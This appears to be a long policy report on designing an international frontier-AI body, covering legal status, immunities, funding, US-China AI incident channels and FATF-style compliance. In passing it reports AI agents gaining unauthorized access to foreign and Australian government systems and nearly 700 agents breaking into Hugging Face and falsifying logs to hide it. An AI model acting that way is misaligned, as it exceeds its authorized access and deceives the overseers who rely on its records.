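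Scholars have argued for decades about whether Interpol is an international organization. Daugirdas and Linos point out that its constitution has no clauses on how states become parties, and that it lets each country "delegate as a Member" a police body. Some scholars therefore still describe it as a non-governmental police organization. Most lawyers now disagree, because an international organization doesn't need a founding treaty and police forces act with the authority of the state. In 2017 Interpol's assembly declared that "country" in the membership clause means "state". The majority has the better case, since the UN, France and the United States all treat Interpol as an international organization. Still, a new body founded without a treaty could face a similarly long dispute.

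Recognition also didn't give Interpol the same immunities everywhere. According to INTERPOL's *Privileges and Immunities*, it had to negotiate them country by country. Austria's federal government made an agreement with it just for nine days of meetings in Vienna in 2023.

In November 2025 Interpol's assembly adopted a General Agreement to replace this patchwork. The English text in the Dutch treaty series (*Algemene Overeenkomst betreffende de privileges en immuniteiten van de Internationale Politie Organisatie*, Tractatenblad, 2026) opens with "The States Parties", so Interpol, which avoided a founding treaty, now has a treaty on its immunities. Katzenberg and Kuthiala (2026), in *Innovations in Multilateralism*, call this a remarkable development in multilateral recognition, though both are Interpol lawyers.

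An article in Just Security argues that members should reject the agreement because it would help autocratic governments misuse Red Notices, Interpol's alerts about wanted people, against journalists and political opponents. Bromund, one of its authors, explains in *GYH Authors Call for Rejection of INTERPOL’s New Privileges and Immunities Agreement* that the US Senate probably wouldn't get to vote on the agreement, because Congress has already given the executive wide powers to grant such immunities. Supporters of an AI body may welcome avoiding a Senate vote, but they should take the complaint about abuse seriously. A false test result could badly harm a developer, and if the body is immune from lawsuits, the developer needs somewhere else to appeal.

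Designers of a new body can't count on sixty years of gradual recognition, but they can write a founding text that makes recognition easier. Under the legal definition that Daugirdas and Linos use, an international organization needs at least one organ with a will of its own, which can come from majority voting or from a secretariat with some independence. A body that decides everything by consensus and has no staff would therefore have a weak claim to being an international organization. A two-thirds voting rule strengthens that claim and also helps the body do its work.

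### An association or foundation under national law

Using a country's ordinary law is much quicker. Under Article 60 of the Swiss Confederation's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a non-commercial association gains legal personality as soon as its articles show that it intends to exist as a corporate body. The articles must be in writing and cover the association's purpose, resources and organization. Once the founders have drafted the articles, adopted them at a meeting and chosen a committee, the association can open a bank account and sign a lease. CAGI's *Association […]* (2023), from a support centre for international organizations in Geneva, is a free template in French and English.

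The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, became a Swiss association in 2013. It began in 1999 as a forum of the G7. After the financial crisis, the G20 leaders called for a new version "with a stronger institutional basis and enhanced capacity", a phrase repeated in its charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012). The charter is not legally binding, but the association's current articles state that its purpose is to promote international financial stability and further the charter's objectives "in its respective current version" (Financial Stability Board, 2025). Members can therefore change these objectives by revising the charter, without amending the articles. The International Council for Harmonisation, the drug-testing body, also became a Swiss association.

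The Board's secretariat gets its immunity from its host, the Bank for International Settlements, not from the articles. An AI body could likewise use an association to sign contracts and a host with immunity to protect its files. Without such a host, a Swiss association is subject to Swiss courts and employment law.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria became a Swiss foundation in 2002. A foundation holds assets for a stated purpose and has a board instead of members. The Fund's founders rejected a treaty almost immediately, partly because many of them were health and development professionals who expected people to die while countries ratified it. The board also gave a lasting say to private actors, which can rarely vote in an intergovernmental organization.

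The founders saved time at the start, but the Global Fund later lost some of it because, as Daugirdas and Linos report, it had to seek immunities under the laws of several countries. In the United States, the president can grant immunities by executive order to a public international organization in which the United States participates under a treaty or an act of Congress. The Global Fund didn't meet that definition, so it needed a separate law. It became an observer at the UN General Assembly in 2009, but some governments objected because the Assembly had reserved that status for states and intergovernmental organizations.

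An AI body might need only a line in a spending bill and the president's signature to qualify for immunity in the United States, because under the statute an act of Congress that funds American participation is enough. After the El Omari ruling, its claim to immunity would be stronger if only governments or their agencies could be members. Companies can still attend working groups, but giving them votes could close off the body's easiest route to that immunity.

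### Borrowing a host's standing

A treaty organization can provide a body with legal standing, staff and money, as the OECD does for the Financial Action Task Force. The host employs the staff and signs the contracts, and its immunities cover the files. Members first have to find a willing host, then agree with it on the budget, who instructs the staff, who may see the files, and what happens to the staff and files if the arrangement ends.

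The drawback is that the body depends on its host. Staff work under the host's rules, and the host's other members may expect access to what the host holds. Hosts also bring their own politics. The OECD already publishes the G7's company reports on AI, but China isn't an OECD member. Governments and central banks set up the Bank for International Settlements in 1930 to handle a financial plan, and its work today has little to do with frontier AI.

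UN agencies include both the United States and China, and a UN connection can attract governments that distrust an American project. The International Organization for Migration spent decades outside the UN system and was seen as American-run. China joined in 2016, as the organization was entering the UN system. When Russia joined in 2020, its envoy mentioned the UN link. A UN link might put off the US government, which opposes global governance of AI.

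### Immunities from the host state, or a lead agency

A body without a treaty organization behind it can ask its host country for immunities. The Egmont Group is a network of financial intelligence units, the agencies that analyse reports of suspicious payments. It set up a permanent secretariat in Toronto, and in 2007 Canada issued an order under its existing law on international organizations. The order gave the group the legal capacities of a corporation, immunity from every form of legal process, and inviolable premises and archives. It also gave staff immunity for their official acts.

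The closest precedent for an AI body is the secretariat of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a trade forum that includes both the United States and China and has no founding treaty. Singapore, which hosts the secretariat, granted it immunities by a similar order.

This is fairly quick if the host has a suitable law. But the order binds only that country's courts, so it wouldn't protect a copy of a test report on a server in California. The protections may also be incomplete. Spain's agreement with the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, protects the premises from entry but doesn't prevent lawsuits.

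The simplest option is to let one member's agency do the work, as the United Kingdom does in coordinating the testing network. The agency already has staff, offices and a budget, and it can sign agreements with developers and protect secrets under national law. But its government controls the files, and that country's courts may be able to order their release. This arrangement works among allies, but neither the United States nor China would leave sensitive model data with the other's agency.

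### What happened to 19 networks praised for being informal

Daugirdas and Linos studied whether informal bodies stay informal by examining 19 networks from *A New World Order*, a 2004 book in which the lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter praised cooperation through networks of government officials. For each network, they recorded whether it had admitted more countries, whether it had created or enlarged a secretariat since 2004, and whether it and its staff had immunity. They counted an organization as immune if it was protected from legal process in at least one country where it had an office.

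They also interviewed a dozen current and former senior officials of international institutions and the US government. All but one of the people they approached agreed to talk, many of them anonymously. The interviews were by phone or video and often lasted more than an hour.

Fifteen of the 19 networks had expanded their membership. Of the 16 with public information on secretariats, 12 had created or enlarged one, though the appendix marks only 11. Nearly all of those secretariats had at least some immunity. The Egmont Group grew from 94 member units in 2004 to 167, while the G7 and G20 stayed small and still have no secretariat.

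Daugirdas and Linos attribute the trend to the other governments, organizations and future employees that have to deal with a body. These outsiders have little time to study an unusual legal form, and their laws and procedures already fit the usual one. When China was setting up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the bank's chief lawyer reassured governments with a spreadsheet comparing the draft charter with those of existing development banks. An informal body is easy to start, but it then needs one special arrangement after another.

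This is convincing for bodies that hire people and sign agreements (the OSCE's drones are a good example), but less so as a general law. Slaughter chose prominent networks, which had more reason to grow than obscure ones. In Vabulas and Snidal's much larger dataset, most of the surviving informal organizations had stayed purely informal. Daugirdas and Linos regard their sample as a hard test because these networks were famous for being informal, but several already had secretariats with immunity in 2004, and one, the North American environmental commission, had a treaty.

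The coding was also generous. The Basel Committee's secretariat counted as enlarged because its staff grew from 14 in 2003 to 17 in 2013. APEC counted as expanded because its membership grew from 12 to 21, but it reached 21 in 1998, before the book came out.

Staff may also want formal status because it benefits them personally. A lawyer at one institution said she could always get her colleagues' attention by mentioning that formal status might make their salaries tax-exempt. A body with a larger secretariat doesn't necessarily achieve more. Daugirdas and Linos claim only that formal organizations have particular advantages, not that they are always better.

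### Staff who can publish an unwelcome result

The body can borrow officials from its members for a year or two, or hire its own staff. Borrowed officials cost the body little and bring recent experience, which matters because AI testing skills go out of date quickly. But their loyalties may be divided, because they will return to an employer who decides on their next promotion. Rival governments will also assume that they take home what they have learned. Permanent staff have less divided loyalties, but they cost more and their skills may go out of date.

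Short contracts can deny officials basic staff privileges and make them look dependent on whoever renews the contract. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati reviewed requests from people who wanted to get off a UN terrorism sanctions list. His recommendations were almost always decisive, but he worked as a consultant on a series of short contracts, so he couldn't escort visitors to his own office and didn't qualify for a UN travel document. For an AI body, a single non-renewable term of about five years would avoid these problems while still bringing in new engineers.

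Legal protection doesn't stop members from pressuring managers. David Lewis, the executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, resigned in 2021 and urged members to protect the secretariat so that it could serve them "without fear or favor". The World Bank has extensive immunities, but a 2021 inquiry found that its management had raised China's position in a business ranking under Chinese pressure. The chief executive at the time denied this. An AI body can reduce this risk by letting staff publish results under agreed rules without asking members each time.

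### Who pays

Assessed contributions are shares that every member must pay, and voluntary contributions are gifts, often for a particular project. Assessed contributions make it possible to hire people for several years, but in a body without a treaty they are usually only a political promise. Voluntary contributions are easier to raise and can keep projects running when members disagree, as they did for the OSCE in Ukraine, but they let donors choose the work. The International Organization for Migration, for example, had a reputation in some circles for taking money for anything.

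A large payer can also threaten to leave, as the United States did during the OSCE's budget talks. Suppose an AI body with 12 members has a budget of €6 million, of which €4 million pays for 20 staff. If the two frontier hosts each contribute 40 percent, losing one would cost the body €2.4 million, equivalent to 12 posts. A cap of 15 percent would reduce the loss to €0.9 million, or between four and five posts, but the other ten members would then have to pay €420,000 each instead of €120,000. Some would refuse, so a higher cap with a year's reserve may be more realistic. If the two hosts paid equal shares, at least neither could claim to have bought more influence than the other.

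AI companies could easily cover such a budget, and arguably should, since they create the risks and benefit from common tests. International bodies have taken private money before. A banking group that included J. P. Morgan & Company helped found the Bank for International Settlements. But a tester that depends on fees from the companies it tests has a reason to be lenient. Governments could avoid this by charging all large developers a levy and passing the money on, so that no company could withdraw its share after a bad result. Gifts from individual developers, including free model access and computing time, should stay out of the core budget because the developer can easily withdraw them.

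### Routes and tasks for a frontier AI body

An association with immunities granted by a neutral host state looks the most practical form for a body that includes both frontier hosts. It avoids the politics of an existing organization, and a lead agency can run the first projects while lawyers set up the association. The table assumes that companies have no vote. Its last column covers only legal protection, which doesn't prevent spying or leaks.

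| Route | International staff | Premises and funds | Confidentiality agreements | Protection from subpoena | Agreements with other organizations | Could it hold confidential model information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure network | On loan only | Through members | Each member signs its own | None of its own | Informal | No |
| Lead national agency | Under one country's rules | Yes | Yes | Depends on national law | Mostly informal | Yes, among allies; no, between rivals |
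| Association or foundation alone | Yes, subject to local work permits | Yes | Yes | Weak | Contracts | Only less sensitive material |
| Association with host-state immunities | Yes | Yes | Yes, with arbitration | Strong in the host state | Contracts; its power to make treaties is uncertain | Yes, if the files stay in the host state |
| Hosting by a treaty organization | Yes, under the host's rules | Yes | Yes, the host signs | Strong where the host has immunity | Yes, through the host | Yes, if the host's other members have no access |
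| Recognition through practice | Yes, in time | Yes, in time | Yes, in time | Varies by country | Yes, though some may dispute their status | Not in its early years |

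## Exchanging incident reports and test results between rivals

A body whose host state protects its files could hold confidential information about AI models, but rival governments would still have to agree to send it. Information that would reassure a rival often also helps it compete or attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese server by accident. The company's full logs might convince Beijing that nobody ordered the break-in, but they would also show how the agent got in, how well it can hack and how closely the company was watching it.

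### Sorting information by what it gives away

The table starts with information that rivals can safely exchange and ends with information they should keep to themselves.

| Information | How it reassures a rival | How the rival could misuse it | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and general test methods | Both sides mean the same thing by "incident" | Hardly at all | Publish |
| Incident warnings | An accident looks less like an attack | Learns of a weakness and can embarrass the sender | Send privately to the affected government |
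| Summary test results | Show roughly what a model can do | Learns how far ahead or behind it is | Share for public models, or in broad bands |
| Test questions and ways around safeguards | Let the rival check the results | Trains models to pass the test, or attacks other models | Withhold, apart from harmless samples |
| Model weights, training methods and unrepaired flaws | Would settle most doubts | Copies the model or exploits the flaw | Do not exchange |

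This order has exceptions. General test methods are usually harmless, but a detailed method for testing what a model knows about pathogens could help someone trying to make a pathogen. A warning may have to mention an unrepaired flaw in the other country's systems so that its engineers can fix it. Information also becomes less sensitive with age, so a rival learns little about a developer's current model from the scores of one replaced a year ago.

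A government can say that an unreleased model scored below some danger level without revealing much, but such a claim is also easy to fake, because a rival can't check it without the questions and the model. Once the model is public, the rival can run its own tests, though the public version may have stronger safeguards than the one the government tested. For unreleased models, governments could exchange broad ratings, such as "no meaningful help to a novice" or "some help", and check each other's ratings with their own tests after release. After several releases, each would have some idea of how much to trust the other's ratings.

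Kyle Chan of Brookings also expects cooperation to start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a model's ordinary answers can be sensitive between the American and Chinese governments. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. China disputed this but still came to the AI talks that month.

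### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Those talks were the two governments' first AI dialogue under the present US administration and took place during a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. A few days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

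The American and Chinese texts are almost the same except for the name of the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text promised one for "AI incidents". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the American term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. That term could give an official an excuse not to report an accident caused by a badly supervised chatbot, on the grounds that the chatbot was never "super intelligence".

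Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Some Chinese analysts have proposed that the two governments start with a shared vocabulary of AI risks, which would not require either side to reveal secrets. The governments would still have to agree on who applies it. Huxiu says the main unresolved question is who decides that something is a serious threat to national security, and that China does not want one side to define this alone.

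Huxiu also cites a CNN report about a near miss that spring. An American military analyst had assessed a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East using a chatbot, which wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the assessment and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Neither government has linked the episode to the channel, though the first AI talks took place two days after CNN's report.

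On 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He had earlier mentioned protocols for runaway agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). China's official summary was more general. In late September, its foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue, but that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

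Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to China's account, the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported that the account named no limits on military systems. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more military decisions than that one, if both sides interpret it the same way.

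The Shenzhen meeting apparently left the details of the incident channel to the officials. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, again under the trade mechanism. The outcome of that round is unclear. Running the dialogue through trade officials gives it senior leaders who meet often, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could then interrupt a safety warning. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions only days before the leaders met.

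According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, a designer should ask for little more than a working channel.

### An incident channel, step by step

EconoTimes pointed out that the public statements don't say who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert. A designer could fill these gaps in the following order.

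A government can only pass on what it knows, so each side first needs a law that makes its AI companies report serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, made this point to VOA. In the United States, the companies that signed the administration's voluntary AI accord agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors and to set up controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) don't include a duty to report incidents to the government.

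The two governments then need a threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects a higher threshold, with the two sides concentrating on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. These views are compatible if severity determines who makes the call. The deadlines in the table are suggestions.

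| Severity | Example | Who makes contact | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent enters a non-public part of a foreign website, with no known harm | Technical staff | 72 hours |
| High | An agent's cyberattack shuts down a hospital | Technical staff, then ministers | 6 hours |
| Extreme | An incident affects nuclear command and control | Leaders | At once |

A low reporting threshold catches accidents early but produces many notices. Huxiu cites a British organization that counted 306 cases of AI systems going out of control in July 2026. If one in ten of those led to a notice across the Pacific, there would be about one a day, which is manageable for a small technical staff but too many for ministers. The threshold could depend on facts such as whose computers the agent entered, so that neither side defines it alone. Either side could also ask about something the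 other had not reported.

Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Self-reporting works mainly for accidents, because no government will announce its own attack, though it might warn about attacks by criminals. The cargo ship incident fits neither category, because the danger came from people who believed a chatbot's mistake. A reporting threshold should also cover such mistakes when they bring armed forces close to contact.

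Each government also has to name a contact who is on duty day and night, with a deputy and a translator. Triolo suggests using technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies for this role. They can explain a software failure better than a diplomat, but they need advance permission to send low-severity notices. If a minister has to approve each notice, the deadline will pass while the minister's office considers whether it makes the government look bad.

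The deadline should start when the company discovers the incident, because nobody can report an accident they don't know about. The EU's data protection law uses the same starting point and gives companies 72 hours to report a breach. After three days a company rarely knows everything, so the first notice has to be allowed to be incomplete. It could read:

> On 18 June, during an internal test, an AI agent from a company in our territory entered non-public parts of a government website in yours. Nobody ordered this. The company has stopped the agent and has found no sign that it read records about individuals, but is still checking. The attached list gives the times and network addresses. We will send a fuller account within ten days.

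This shows the recipient where to look but reveals little about the model. It omits the company's name, the model's capabilities and the instructions the agent was following.

The recipient should confirm within a few hours that it has received the notice, without saying whether it accepts the explanation. Without this confirmation, the sender can't tell whether the recipient is angry or hasn't read the notice. The recipient also should not reveal whether it had already noticed the intrusion, since that would show how good its defences are.

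The sender of an incident report can make its logs checkable for later changes before deciding whether to share them. It computes a hash of the logs, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter, and includes the hash in its first notice. The recipient can't reconstruct the logs from the hash. If the sender shows the logs to the recipient or a neutral expert in a follow-up, they compute the hash again and compare. A match shows that nobody changed the logs after the notice, but not that they were accurate before it. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Investigators therefore need the victim's records as well.

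The last step is to protect what the two sides have shared, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on this. The governments could agree to use notices only to respond to the incident, not as evidence for sanctions, export controls or public accusations. Neither can enforce this against the other, but a government that leaks a notice can expect the next one to contain less. The companies that supply the facts will also say less if they expect them to become public. An international secretariat with legal immunity could relay notices and keep the files out of court, but it should not delay an urgent call.

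### The Australian portal, 84 days later

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence that the agent had accessed records tied to individual patients.

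The table assumes a rule that gives the company 72 hours from discovery. The ranges cover every possible discovery date in August.

| Step | Actual delay | Delay with a 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company discovers the access | 44 to 74 days | 44 to 74 days |
| The company tells the affected government | 10 to 40 days | 3 days at most |
| Total | 84 days | At most 47 to 77 days |

The 72-hour rule would have saved between 7 and 37 days. More than half of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the intrusion, whichever day in August that was, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that part. A duty to check what agents with internet access have done, for example within a week of each test, would have helped more. With both rules, Canberra would have received the notice within about ten days of the end of the test, provided that the check found the intrusion. The controls on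 unexpected access that the American companies promised in December deal with the period before discovery, and may be more useful than a reporting rule.

OpenAI could contact Australia directly, and Australia is a US ally. If the portal had been Chinese, the company would probably have had to tell American officials first, and they would have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. Under Triolo's trigger they would have sent a notice because an agent gained unauthorized access, but under Chan's they would not have, because nobody has reported serious harm. Under either trigger, a Chinese engineer who found the traces in July would have gone weeks without an explanation.

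A bilateral channel also excludes Australia, which agreed that November to set up its own AI dialogue with China, covering safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. If every pair of countries built its own channel, a body with 12 members would need 66 channels. A shared notice format and list of contacts would do the same job with less work.

### Have rivals used such channels in crises?

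Several rivals have set up crisis channels through a short memorandum or a joint statement, and their record is mixed.

| Channel | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, memorandum of 1963 | Arab–Israeli war, 1967 | Both leaders used it, exchanging about twenty messages |
| The same hotline | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | The US protested; Moscow answered that the Afghan government had invited its troops |
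| US–Russia cyber link, joint statement of 2013 | Interference in the US election, 2016 | The US sent a warning; Russia's reply was noncommittal |
| US–China defence telephone link, agreed in 2008 | Chinese balloon over the US, 2023 | China declined a call from the US defence secretary |
| Hotline between Indian and Pakistani military commanders | Indian missile fired into Pakistan by accident, 2022 | Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately; India explained in public two days later |
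| The same hotline | Fighting in May 2025 | Commanders used it to arrange a ceasefire |

The 1967 case is the closest to what an AI channel is for. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the United States was sending aircraft to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think the Americans were joining the war. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also takes the Cold War contacts as a model. He warns that the United States and China have no shared criteria for reporting an AI incident or shared understanding of how to respond to one, so either could mistake an accident for an attack.

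When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, the two countries' commanders had a hotline, but the embarrassed Indian government did not promptly use it. An AI company and its government would have the same reason to delay reporting an accident, so a reporting deadline and advance permission to send reports matter more than the communications equipment.

States also keep lists of contacts for cyber incidents. The OSCE's list includes Russia and the United States, and more than a hundred states have joined a global list that the UN opened in 2024. Officials send test messages to check that contacts still answer, but there is little public evidence that rivals have used the lists in a serious crisis. This is weak evidence that the lists fail, since governments may keep successful exchanges secret and complain publicly about unanswered messages.

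### Symbolic channels and false notices

China's refusal to take the 2023 call is the best evidence for the view that such channels are symbolic. Beijing has withdrawn military contact to show displeasure, and it could do the same with an AI channel. Refusing calls between technical staff makes less of a public point, so those calls are more likely to continue during a quarrel, though the staff can't stop a military response by themselves. Routine use should also help, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) suggest in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. If the two governments published how many notices and test messages they exchanged each year, without the contents, outsiders could tell whether the channel was in use.

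A government could also attack on purpose and then report an accident. Whether notices are still worth having depends on how often attackers would do this. Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in a Chinese network and think there is a 30 percent chance that Washington ordered it. Suppose also that Washington sends a prompt notice after 80 percent of accidents, and a false one after 20 percent of attacks. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance of an attack once a notice arrives is

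(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 10%

If no notice arrives, it is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

If attackers also sent false notices 80 percent of the time, the chance would stay at 30 percent and the channel would be useless for this purpose. Requiring every notice to include times and network addresses that the victim can check can discourage false notices. An attacker who wants to stay in the network would rather not give correct details, because they help the victim find and remove the intruder. This requirement doesn't help with secret training runs, since a government that cheats on a slowdown has no reason to report itself. The channel therefore would not shorten the detection delay on which restraint depends.

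The second result is that having a channel makes silence look like guilt, because officials come to expect notices. But a company will also be silent if it takes two months to discover an accident. The victim should therefore be able to ask about an incident without waiting for a notice. If the question included a time and a network address, the company would know where to search, and its deadline for answering could run from that day.

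## Getting members to comply without binding obligations

An incident channel is useful only while both governments keep sending notices, and a shared test is useful only while their institutes keep running it. Without a treaty, members have no legal duty to do either. Designers worried about this should first ask how much a legal duty would improve compliance.

### How much would a treaty add?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 quantitative studies of what treaties achieved and combines the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance mostly had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

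Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was associated with better results. The other three design features it examined, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules, made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses, Poirier told Nautilus. Reciprocity may explain this. A country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, but governments have no similar response when another government mistreats its own citizens, as *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* notes.

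The results also depended on the date from which researchers measured the effects. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that effects were largest when measured from signature, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Since the legal duty begins only at entry into force, the negotiations and publicity may cause most of the effect, and a declaration can have those too. But governments may also change their laws early because they know a binding duty is coming.

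A strength of the synthesis is that its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, planned the comparisons by field and by enforcement in advance. Its weaknesses are mostly those of the underlying studies. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members differ from non-members to begin with. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with an increase in child labour that it is unlikely to have caused. Enforcement may look effective partly because governments accept penalties only for breaking commitments they already meant to keep, a version of the warning by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom about easy compliance. Hoffman and colleagues also combined the different outcomes by converting them to Z-statistics, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from chance but not its size.

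The synthesis also did not compare treaties with non-binding agreements, but health policy offers a rough comparison. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports interviews in four rich countries about the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Eleven months after the code was adopted, and again after four years, most interviewees said it had not significantly changed their country's policy. The same organization's tobacco treaty gave Uruguay a strong argument when it had to defend a tobacco control measure before a tribunal, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. But that article also warns that treaty talks are expensive and can fail.

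Environmental agreements allow a closer comparison, because governments have often made binding and non-binding promises about the same pollution. Binding conventions on the North Sea had made slow progress when ministers issued a non-binding declaration in London in 1987, promising to roughly halve the phosphorus and nitrogen reaching sensitive waters by 1995. Most countries met the phosphorus target, but most missed the one for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. In 1988, European governments signed a binding protocol that only froze nitrogen oxide emissions. Twelve of them also promised a 30 percent cut in a separate non-binding declaration, and several missed that target.

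David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, who edited a collection of such cases in 1998, concluded that governments comply with most binding commitments because they make only modest ones, and that they promise more when the text is not binding. Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad found in 2006 that non-binding agreements were good for setting ambitious goals quickly, while binding ones were better for carrying them out. The North Sea ministers' declarations worked with the support of the older conventions and European law.

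A treaty would make a promise to slow AI development more serious, but without penalties it would not reduce the temptation to cheat.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force is the best-known body that has something like penalties but no founding treaty. The G7 leaders called for it in July 1989, in a short paragraph about drug money in their Paris summit declaration, and asked it to report within a year. Börekci Şahan (2025), in *Evolving Phenomenon*, describes its first years. Its 16 members produced Forty Recommendations on what governments should do about money laundering. In the second year they filled in questionnaires about their own progress, then agreed to inspect one another. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered to be inspected, and France went first in January 1992.

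The members of the Financial Action Task Force decided early on to stay informal so that they could adapt their rules quickly. The *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (Oxford International Organizations, 2015) records that ministers renewed the mandate each time it expired, in 1994, 1999, 2004 and 2012. The task force's remit grew from drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes, then to terrorist financing in 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. In 2019 ministers removed the expiry date. The 2012 mandate is, by its own terms, not legally binding, but under it members commit to carrying out the recommendations and to undergoing reviews that the task force publishes.

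The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) was not designed to punish anyone. In its early years, members couldn't even agree to publish a "white list" of countries with good systems against money laundering, according to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020). Its first serious threats were against its own members. Turkey had no law against money laundering until the task force publicly warned banks about the country in 1996. Austria gave up anonymous savings passbooks in 2000, after the other members threatened to suspend it.

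That year the members began assessing non-members. In four months they reviewed dozens of places and listed more than a dozen, including Russia, as uncooperative. They added eight more in 2001. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly criticized the process. By 2006 every name had come off the list, and the members suspended the process. They redesigned it in 2007 and again in 2010. Case-Ruchala and Nance take the redesigns as a sign that the earlier versions had disappointed the members.

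Russia came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. In 2005, with Russian support, the UN Security Council strongly urged all states to follow the recommendations. The General Assembly endorsed them in 2006, and China joined the task force in 2007. Daugirdas and Linos argue that the threat of losing access to American financial markets was not enough and that the task force also needed legal authority and broad participation. The task force now has 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply its standards to most other countries. In total, about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its rules, up from 16 at the start.

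In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the task force suspended a member for the first time. Russia lost its place at the meetings but still had to follow the standards, and it stayed in the regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine asked the task force to go further and put Russia on the blacklist, which would have been a warning to banks everywhere to treat Russian business as high-risk. Other large members, reportedly including China and India, objected, and over the next two years the task force did not list Russia. Because the members decide by consensus, a few allies can block the listing of a large country.

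### From a review to a listing and back

South Africa, a member since 2003, has been through the whole procedure.

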